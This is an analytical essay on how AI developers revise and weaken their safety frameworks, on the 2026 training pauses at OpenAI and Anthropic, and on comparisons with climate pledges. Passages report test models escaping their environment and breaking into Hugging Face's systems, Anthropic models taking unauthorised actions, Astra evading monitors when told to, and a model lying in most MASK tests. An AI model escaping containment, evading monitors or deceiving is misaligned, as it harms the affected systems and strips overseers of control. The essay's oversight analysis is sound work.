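Developers have not become clearer about their changes so far. Among revisions that came with an account of what changed, the share of changes that were silent on the strict reading rose from 60% in the three revisions before 2026 to 67% in the five since. On the lenient reading, it rose from 23% to 35%. The weakening share fell slightly, from 78% to 72%, but that comparison includes xAI's revisions.

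These figures don't show that the law failed. Different companies revised their frameworks in the two periods. Of the two companies that made revisions in both, DeepMind's strict rate fell from 75% to 48%, while Anthropic's rose from 56% to 67%. The comparison also leaves out four Anthropic revisions from 2026 that came with redlines. Including them would make the later period look better, though they changed much less than version 3.0 did.

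Zhu could find no explanation for the 44 material changes in xAI's June 2026 framework, which were made after California's duty to explain material modifications took effect. Whether xAI broke the law would depend partly on what counts as a material modification, which no definition settles.

The law may even have encouraged some weakening, because a legal minimum can give a company that had promised more a respectable reason to do less. Microsoft moved from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to every twelve, giving as its reason to "align with regulatory obligations". Twelve months is the longest interval the EU Code allows.

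Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. For DeepMind's research threshold, the entry might read: "We removed the 2x example and the 2020–2024 baseline. The threshold no longer covers models that could accelerate research but have not, so it is weaker." A developer that has just edited its framework could write this in a minute, whereas an outsider has to compare two long documents to find the change. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) already provides something similar for its Roadmap goals.

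Such a list would be especially useful to auditors, who would otherwise accept every earlier unannounced change when they check a company against its current framework. More developers will soon have auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Members of Congress have also proposed three bills under which a new federal regulator would have advanced models evaluated and could block dangerous ones.

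A duty to list changes would mainly make weakened promises easier to notice, which matters because so few people look for them. It would not stop developers from weakening their promises. Meta changed "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and listed the change. Developers would also decide which changes were material, unless the law defined the term or a regulator checked. And a company that expects to have to publish every weakening might make fewer specific promises.

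### Newer versions

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July, was still current when the company last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026. Some revisions since February have strengthened the policy. For example, version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company alongside its board, request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

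Other revisions have changed the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic reworded the automated research threshold in February, April and July 2026, as it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached the old one. It published redlines for the last two changes, so readers can check them. But repeated changes to a threshold that models are approaching deserve more scrutiny than the same edits would have had in 2023.

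OpenAI is rewriting its framework after a model reached the highest threshold. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches that threshold, called "Critical". A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not specified those safeguards. Sixteen months after publishing version 2, OpenAI found that a model called Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September 2026 that it was. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that another unreleased OpenAI model had meanwhile broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

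OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company "will evolve" its framework to cover training as well as deployment. Coca-Cola used the same verb when it lowered its packaging goals, but OpenAI has a better reason for the change. The Hugging Face incident showed that a model can do damage before its release, which is new information about what a framework needs to cover. OpenAI also tightened its security and monitoring before rewriting the framework.

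OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes safeguards from research through to release, but the company does not appear to have published the new framework by early December. When it does, readers will need to compare it with two documents, including OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026. That framework has its own risk levels and process for making changes, so a commitment removed from one document may reappear in another with different wording.

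## Promises to pause AI development

The promise to pause caused more argument than anything else Anthropic removed from its safety framework in February 2026. Keeping it could have badly hurt Anthropic, because a company that stops training new models while its rivals continue may lose customers, staff and investors. By December both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their work anyway, mostly for reasons other than a written promise.

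### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first version of Anthropic's policy included the words "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (quoted in full in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the 2026 rewrite). *Scaling* means training larger and more capable models. The promise applied whenever Anthropic could scale faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place. If Anthropic could train a model in June but wouldn't have the necessary safeguards until the following March, it would have to wait nine months to train or release the model, or five years if the safeguards took that long.

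Williams and Freund report that a footnote in the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it. Version 2, in October 2024, widened the exception. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to admit how risky AI systems had become, including its own, and press the US government to act.

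In 2023, Anthropic could use the exception only in response to a clearly bad actor, but from October 2024 it could do so if a competitor was just less careful. The promise to pause had become conditional on what rivals did, though many people still read it as a firm commitment.

### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include keeping the ASL-3 safeguards and pursuing the goals in its Roadmap. The industry recommendations are stricter. For example, a developer whose model could automate the work of large research teams should make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest access couldn't use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it will promote these recommendations, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

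Anthropic still promises to delay its work in some situations, all of which depend on competitors. The table lists its commitments about competitors. A model currently counts as "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has catastrophic risk under control, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
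| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay in a close race where one competitor is careless. Anthropic gave that situation as its main reason for rewriting the policy.

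The rewrite also changed what happens when Anthropic doesn't know enough about a competitor. Suppose a rival is about to finish a highly capable model, Anthropic's safeguards aren't ready, and nobody outside the rival knows how good its safeguards are. Version 2 required Anthropic to pause unless it concluded that the rival's safeguards fell short, whereas version 3.0 lets it continue unless it has strong evidence that they are good enough. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so this change may matter more than the wording of any single promise.

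If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because its rivals' models are dangerous too, it must explain its reasoning in a published risk report, which its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would alarm the public as much as a pause would. They are probably right, since a company that keeps selling a product while calling it dangerous looks less worried than one that stops selling it.

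### Why Anthropic dropped it

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, and Anthropic itself defended the change with an argument that has roughly four premises:

1. The risk from AI depends on every developer, so one developer's pause does little if its rivals go on.
2. A pause hands the lead to less careful developers, and the company that pauses loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.
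3. The old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to stop.
4. No company may be able to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

They concluded that Anthropic should not promise in advance to pause alone, although it might still decide to.

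The claim that a pause by one company does little is more convincing for some dangers than for others. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, Anthropic prevents little harm by withholding its own. But a model that escapes its developer's control is dangerous whatever rivals do, and the developer can prevent that escape by not training the model.

Whether a pause by one company makes the world safer depends on how its rivals react. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic's models have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year and each of two rivals' models has a 2% chance. If the three risks are independent, the total is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4.9%. If Anthropic pauses and the rivals' risks stay the same, the total falls to about 4.0%. Each rival's risk would have to rise from 2% to about 2.5% to cancel that benefit.

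That could happen if the rivals sped up to exploit the gap, or if they had been copying Anthropic's safeguards and Anthropic stopped inventing new ones. A rival might equally take the pause as a warning, or use it as an excuse to slow down too. Anthropic had no example to cite and acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

The argument about incentives is stronger, because tests for dangerous abilities often leave room for judgement. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. A company that must stop work if it decides the risk is high will be tempted to read ambiguous results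 as evidence that the risk is low.

Anthropic could have dealt with that temptation while keeping the pause, by letting outside evaluators decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. It argued at the time that no well-established organisations did this kind of review, though by October it had evaluators working inside the company.

### What critics made of the change

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later changed their minds. They argue that Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. Relying on the exception would have given the company a reason to play down how much its own models added to the risk. They think being honest about the limits is better than having a promise that the company wouldn't keep.

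A fourth choice was to promise a shorter pause, such as three months. This would set a developer back far less than an open-ended pause and still show governments that the company took the danger seriously. Williams and Freund value a pause partly as a credible signal that could prompt others to act.

They still make two criticisms despite having changed their minds. The first is that other developers may use Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own promises without publishing anything like its risk reports. The second is that if the problem is that no company can realistically act alone, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. Anthropic has since pushed harder. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), called for developers to improve their models more slowly. In November he outlined legislation that would include speed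 limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving AI.

Mowshowitz also thinks it was better to drop the promise openly than to break it later, but says Anthropic should still be trusted less for it. He points out that version 2 let Anthropic lower its safeguards only if another developer had crossed a threshold or was about to, while version 3.0 lets Anthropic cross first. Anthropic's account of the change makes this difference easy to overlook. A company ahead of its rivals can hardly say that it is only matching them, although the promise to delay when it has a clear lead partly addresses this problem.

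Chris Painter of METR feared a different problem. Without a fixed threshold that lets everyone see when something has changed, he worries about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger grows gradually and no single event sets off an alarm.

### How binding was it?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made "any kind of U-turn". The policy had always allowed revisions, and since 2024 it had contained an exception broad enough to cover an ordinary competitor. On a strict reading, Anthropic never promised to pause unconditionally.

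But Anthropic's staff had encouraged people to read it as a stronger commitment. Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since said that he was describing the policy's conditions, not claiming that they would never change.

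Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, gives what seems the fairest account. He says the early versions were ambiguous about what a "commitment" was, and that nobody at the company had a secret text that settled it. He also says that Anthropic's policy and staff made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He thinks this showed poor judgement and deserves criticism, and says he was among those who acted poorly.

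How people understood the promise matters because they acted on it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge, argues that Anthropic used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and make the case for voluntary promises when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. Thomas accepts that the policy played some part in recruitment but disputes the point about regulation, saying the aim was to show that such rules worked so that governments could adopt them.

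Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the policy, which he calls unworkable, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking its promises. These views are compatible because breaking a mistaken promise may be the best remaining option, but it still gives others reason to trust the next promise less.

Anthropic withdrew this pledge before it came due, so the company never missed it. Thomas says staff were already discussing something like version 3.0 in January 2025, so the company had more than a year to tell outsiders that the promise was in doubt.

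The promise did some good while it lasted, as Anthropic credits the policy with motivating it to build stronger safeguards. These include the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, which Anthropic had running in May 2025 without having to pause. The main benefit of a promise to pause may be that it gives staff a reason to finish the safeguards in time. Mowshowitz doubts that the Roadmap's goals, which carry no threat of a pause, will be as strong a motivation.

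### OpenAI's clause about competitors

Since at least April 2025, OpenAI's safeguards have also depended partly on its rivals' behaviour. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases or develops a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

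This is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 exception, which set no minimum for Anthropic's own safeguards and applied even if a rival was only about to cross a threshold. If every developer adopted OpenAI's clause and obeyed it, they couldn't drag one another's safeguards down, since a developer can use the clause only while its safeguards stay stronger than those of the rival it cites. But a single developer with no such rule could pull all the others down to just above its own level.

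OpenAI's rule requiring safeguards during development covers models that the company expects to reach its "Critical" level as well as those that already have. If OpenAI doesn't have the safeguards, it has to stop the affected work until it does or break the rule, although the rule isn't phrased as a promise to pause.

### OpenAI's pauses in August 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the process strengthens whatever behavior succeeded. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring.

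OpenAI was also testing Astra, a model not involved in the break-in. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had Critical cyberattack capabilities. It stopped any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, it disclosed the two-week pause and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns.

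OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and released it two days later. The release came 27 days after the first warning.

The pauses were short, but OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. Some Astra training and testing stayed on hold well after the two weeks ended, because OpenAI had not yet moved it to more secure systems.

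It is harder to say whether the safeguards were good enough for the release. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Monitoring was one of the three kinds of protection OpenAI had said it relied on.

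OpenAI decided for itself that the safeguards were sufficient, and outsiders had no published standard to hold it to. In April 2025 it had written that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it hadn't done so by the time Astra reached that level. OpenAI therefore had to work out what the requirement meant while deciding whether it had met it, with a finished product waiting.

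Even so, OpenAI didn't invoke the clause on competitors in its announcements about Astra, and it held back work as its framework required. This is evidence in favour of written promises, but it would be stronger if the Hugging Face break-in hadn't just given OpenAI another strong reason to do the same thing.

### Anthropic's pauses

On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a similar pause. Thirteen days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training in some environments after its own models took unauthorised actions.

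Anthropic paused some AI training so it could install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its test environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work. This is a sensible way to end a pause because it depends on what the teams have finished, not how long they have been away.

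The November delay was a larger step. In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described several "voluntary and unilateral" actions by Anthropic. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, gives the terms:

- Anthropic postponed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
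- It wanted the time to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment.
- It moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects that include alignment.
- It said it wasn't responding to any particular incident.

According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. Models already on sale stayed available, and the word "general" seems to allow Anthropic to give a new model to selected customers.

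Anthropic was slowing down alone nine months after saying that it couldn't commit to pausing alone. These positions are consistent, because the company had objected to promising a pause in advance and had never ruled one out. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and describes what Anthropic is doing as slowing down. But the delay is in some tension with the premise that one developer's restraint achieves little. Amodei answers that a leading company can get others to follow its example, which was also the original argument for the 2023 policy.

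The pause Anthropic promised in 2023 would have lasted until the safeguards were ready. The new delay is due to end in January, though Anthropic has left itself room to extend it. If training starts then, outsiders will have little basis for judging whether the work was finished unless Anthropic publishes what it set out to achieve.

In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit that he had been wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". Six weeks is a modest delay by that standard, and it isn't obviously costly. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the fear that investors would punish a developer for slowing down a little.

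### Which pauses did a promise require?

A developer may pause because it promised to, because something went wrong, or because it simply chooses to. We can usually tell which by asking whether continuing would have broken its own policy and, if not, whether it was responding to an incident.

| Pause | Main cause | Reason for classing it this way |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause in some training | Incident | It followed the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI used it to secure its training systems |
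| OpenAI's halt to Astra work that didn't meet stricter controls, from 7 August | Written promise | Its framework requires safeguards during development for models that are, or may soon be, Critical |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest run, until 28 August | Promise and incident | The run was for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI cited both the break-in and Astra's abilities |
| Anthropic's pause in some training environments | Incident | It followed unauthorised actions by Anthropic's models |
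| Anthropic's delay to pretraining and general releases, November | Free choice | No incident prompted it, and Anthropic didn't say that its policy required it |

Some of these cases are less clear than the table suggests. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune, but it later dated the two-week pause to just after the break-in and said what needed fixing. Fortune also described OpenAI's framework as a commitment to pause at Critical, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. The framework did require the slowdown in work on Astra after 7 August, but it doesn't explain the earlier pause in training other models.

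Neither Anthropic's policy nor an accident required its November delay, but the company was under heavy public criticism at the time, so the choice was not entirely free.

A written promise clearly required one of the five pauses and contributed to another. Both were at OpenAI and lasted weeks. No developer has yet faced a promise that required it to pause for a year or more while its competitors kept going, which is the case that worried Anthropic.

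### The antitrust suit

If pausing alone is too costly, developers could agree to pause together, but US competition law makes that risky. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The accusation is based on public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). US lawmakers had made a similar accusation against the Net-Zero Banking Alliance before it closed.

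As with the banks, the legal risk comes from agreeing to act together. OpenAI and Anthropic paused at different times and for different stated reasons, and each company presented its pause as its own decision. The subscribers would have to show that the companies had an agreement and weren't just expressing similar opinions. Clauses about competitors may be a problem here, because a company that publishes one tells its rivals how it will respond if they hold back.

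Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work needn't wait for one. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption. Most opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies to share safety research, but it seems less likely to reassure their lawyers about an agreement to hold back products, which is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent.

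The suit strengthens Anthropic's case for government action, because a law that slowed every developer wouldn't require them to agree with each other. The suit also gives a company that doesn't want to slow down a respectable reason not to discuss slowing down.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the organisers also cited the company's decision to drop its pause commitment. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. They ranged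 from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

Amodei's essay, published twelve days later, defends the strategy the statement attacks. He concedes that a leading developer speeds up the whole field, and that Anthropic has made many mistakes in balancing this against its influence. But he argues that Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, and that the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. The November delay is an example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

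Amodei also makes a promise of sorts in the essay, writing that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The 2023 policy tied a pause to whether Anthropic had particular safeguards in place, which outsiders could at least ask about, but they have no similar way to check whether Anthropic's leaders have changed their minds.

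## Whether the climate record predicts what AI developers will do

People were comparing AI pledges with climate pledges by August 2023, a month after the first White House commitments on AI. A commentary in the Press Herald (2023) that month cited the Paris climate accord as an example of how rivalry between countries undermines shared rules, and warned that voluntary commitments create "an illusion of safety". *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, makes the comparison more directly. It argues that voluntary climate commitments have often achieved little, so voluntary commitments may not be enough to govern AI either.

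Other comparisons concern governments. Tech Policy Press compares AI summits with UN climate talks and discusses the Kyoto Protocol, which exempted China from emissions caps. American politicians turned against the treaty because they thought caps would hurt the US economy while China could burn coal without limit. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pause commitment.

### The argument from analogy

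For companies, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies set their own emissions pledges, get much of the credit early, pay much of the cost late, and rarely suffer for breaking them.
2. Because of these features, such pledges tend to slip, often before the deadline and without an announcement.
3. AI safety frameworks have the same features.
4. So AI developers' promises will tend to slip in the same ways.

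Whether the climate record predicts what AI developers will do depends heavily on why emissions pledges slip. If they slip mainly because furnaces are expensive to replace, their similarities to safety frameworks hardly matter.

The first premise is mostly true. Companies' environmental ratings rise when they announce targets, and the press rarely reports a miss. But SBTi checks many of the targets, and share prices fall slightly when companies announce them.

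If "tend to slip" means "usually slip", the second premise is false, because 61% of companies with 2020 targets reported meeting them. The evidence better supports the premise's claim about how pledges slip, because disappearances outnumbered admitted failures by more than three to one. Rising global emissions are weak evidence that pledges fail, because they include emissions from companies that promised nothing. In a 2025 lecture reviewed by ECGI, a corporate governance institute, the economist Marcin Kacperczyk asked why global emissions were still rising when so many companies had promised to cut theirs.

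There is better evidence that weak penalties help cause pledges to slip. Managers go to great lengths to meet earnings targets, which investors punish them for missing. Companies did more to keep worldwide cage-free egg promises in regions where they faced pressure from laws and campaigners, though cage-free eggs were also easier to buy there. The evidence that early credit causes slipping is weaker.

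### Do safety frameworks have the same features?

Safety frameworks are even more clearly self-set than emissions targets, because no body like SBTi approves them. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI, from court rulings on sentencing software to developers' voluntary commitments, and judged the voluntary commitments to have the weakest institutional design. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, Gallagher makes the same complaint more bluntly, saying that developers write their own rules and then judge whether they have followed them.

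The costs of a safety framework come late, but less consistently than those of a factory refit. A framework costs a developer little until a model approaches a threshold, when it may delay a product that is nearly ready. But a developer that wants to avoid the delay has to pay for safeguards beforehand, as Anthropic did with its biological-weapons classifiers.

Developers also seem to get credit early. Anthropic's policy helped it recruit, and Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, applauded the companies that published frameworks around the Paris summit. But nobody has measured this credit the way Jiang and colleagues did for climate targets.

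Whether developers suffer for breaking their promises is harder to say. In August 2025, a week after xAI set its 50% limit on lying in the MASK test, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, according to Gallagher. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. No law then required the company to follow its framework. California's law now does, but its maximum fine of $1 million is less than half an hour's revenue for Anthropic, which was reportedly earning close to $20 billion a year in early 2026.

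Companies that break their safety frameworks can face penalties other than fines. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* claimed in 2024 that companies could violate their frameworks "without serious repercussions". A reader replied that a company that abandons a promise looks untrustworthy to regulators and its own staff. If it used the promise in advertising, or its shares trade publicly, it may also face lawsuits. The risk of lawsuits is growing, as Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public (Fortune, 2026).

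Anthropic's reputation suffered somewhat after it dropped its pause commitment. Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its promises, and that some had concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Almost nobody noticed when 320 companies' climate targets disappeared. So the third premise holds well for who sets the promises and fairly well for when the costs arrive, but a leading AI developer is much more likely to be criticized for breaking a promise than a company that drops a climate target.

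### Companies that have made both kinds of promise

Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have both safety frameworks and net-zero goals. Fortune reports that their emissions are now rising sharply because of the data centres they are building for AI. Three of the four have revised their safety frameworks, each weakening some commitments and strengthening others.

This may reflect the cost of competing in AI more than how seriously these companies take promises. Competition makes it expensive both to limit emissions and to hold back a model. If so, we should expect both kinds of promise to come under pressure at the same time. A study of emissions targets that ended in 2020 could not have shown this.

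Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers whose safety promises attract the most attention, have no climate record of their own to examine. Neither has made a net-zero pledge or disclosed its emissions, though Anthropic has joined a group that funds carbon removal.

### Objections to the analogy

Missed deadlines can teach us something about AI safety promises, even though most of those have triggers instead of dates, because a company can also slip by denying that a trigger has been reached. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cyberattack abilities. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing goals of its own. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods, an ability it said it had no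 robust way to test. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

Google faced a similar dispute the same month. It had promised in its framework to run new tests after "a material increase in performance". An updated version of its Deep Think system scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its tests of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then added that it had run further tests and found the system safe. The system may well have been safe, but outsiders saw no new evaluation when it came out.

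Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky says the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to it, but his account suggests that a conditional promise can slip because of a disputed test result, even if the developer never edits the text or misses a date. The climate record is therefore an incomplete guide to AI promises, but that is no reason to expect them to hold up better than climate pledges.

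A more promising difference is that many AI commitments fall due within months, so the managers who made them are usually still there to keep them. The climate record suggests this helps only a little, since companies failed to file net-zero plans within a few years. xAI likewise missed a three-month deadline to finish a document. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that AI moves faster than climate change and affects competition more immediately. A short deadline also leaves a company less time to catch up if it starts late.

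Only about a dozen developers have frameworks, and journalists and watchdogs read them closely. The Irish Times' *Weakening corporate climate pledges is a symptom of waning momentum* (2025) suggests that companies retreat when attention drifts, so developers under this scrutiny ought to do better. Scrutiny makes it harder to drop a promise silently, but a company can still drop it openly. In 2018, after its employees protested against a military project, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the promise in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics, and Wildeford was among those who wrote about it immediately. Anthropic's pause commitment was also one of the most closely watched promises in the industry.

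An AI developer, on the other hand, could lose everything if its model caused a catastrophe, whereas Northfield's emissions do almost all their damage to other people. But this still doesn't give the developer enough reason to be careful. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion, and a delay costing it $5 billion would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. If a catastrophe would destroy the company, the delay saves it an expected $1 billion (1% of $100 billion), which is less than the delay costs. If the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage to the world, the same delay saves everyone together an expected $100 billion.

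This leaves out the courts, and it leaves out that managers care about more than the company's value, including their own lives. Wildeford explains that courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent. A safeguard that most developers have adopted voluntarily could become the standard for judging the rest. But if developers loosen their practices together, the standard may become looser too.

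Defenders of the frameworks can reasonably say that the early versions were experiments. Nobody in 2023 knew which tests would work, and a voluntary trial can show governments what to put into law. If Anthropic discovered that no company could build the strongest safeguards alone, that was a useful result. But an experiment is useful to other people only if they learn how it turned out. Developers should then have reported loosened commitments as clearly as tightened ones, but Zhu found that they didn't. Calling a framework an experiment is also more convincing if the developer did so when recruiting staff and persuading governments.

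Perhaps the best reason to expect AI to differ from climate is that a visible incident can force action, whereas no single tonne of carbon dioxide causes an accident that its emitter must immediately explain. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. Other industries have also changed after disasters. Wildeford gives the example of a dam in Austin, Pennsylvania, whose collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law.

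That pattern requires an accident serious enough to frighten people but small enough to recover from. Wildeford points out that the worst AI failures might leave no chance to recover. Companies may also prepare mainly for whatever has just gone wrong. A break-in gives a developer a strong reason to secure its test environments, but less reason to improve its safeguards against biological weapons.

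### Why the percentages can't be carried across

Of the 1,041 companies with 2020 emissions targets, 39% missed their targets or had targets that disappeared. In the framework revisions that Zhu traced, developers weakened, removed or moved out 43% of existing commitments. These percentages measure different things, since the first is a share of companies and the second is a share of commitments.

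The climate study counts companies when their targets expired, whereas Zhu counts edits to individual commitments when a developer published a new version. Suppose ten developers each make 50 commitments. If one developer weakens 40 and the others change nothing, 8% of commitments are weaker, at 10% of developers. If every developer weakens one, only 2% of commitments are weaker, but at 100% of developers. All seven developers in Zhu's data with more than one version weakened at least one commitment, so the figure could be reported as 43% by Zhu's count or 100% by counting those developers.

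Edits also don't show whether a developer kept its promise. A developer can weaken a commitment and still exceed the old standard in practice, or leave the text unchanged and ignore it. xAI released a model that failed its framework's 50% limit on lying, but the limit stayed in the framework until June 2026, so for most of a year anyone counting edits would have considered that promise intact.

To get comparable figures, someone would have to list each developer's promises, wait for them to fall due, and check whether the developer did what the original text required. Few have fallen due, and outsiders often can't tell when one has. For now, the climate record offers only expectations about which promises will slip, and how.

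### Six predictions

The table lists what we would expect if AI promises slip for the reasons that emissions pledges do.

| Prediction | Result so far | Main case |
|---|---|---|
| Developers loosen promises before they bind | Borne out, with an important exception | Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before first applying it; OpenAI kept its rule for Critical models |
| Developers are quieter about loosening than tightening | Borne out | Zhu found weakenings silent more often than strengthenings |
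| Promises that depend on rivals fall together | Borne out, but the cause is unclear | Four leading developers weakened commitments to pause |
| Developers keep near goals better than far ones | Untested | OpenAI's four-year research goal falls due in July 2027 |
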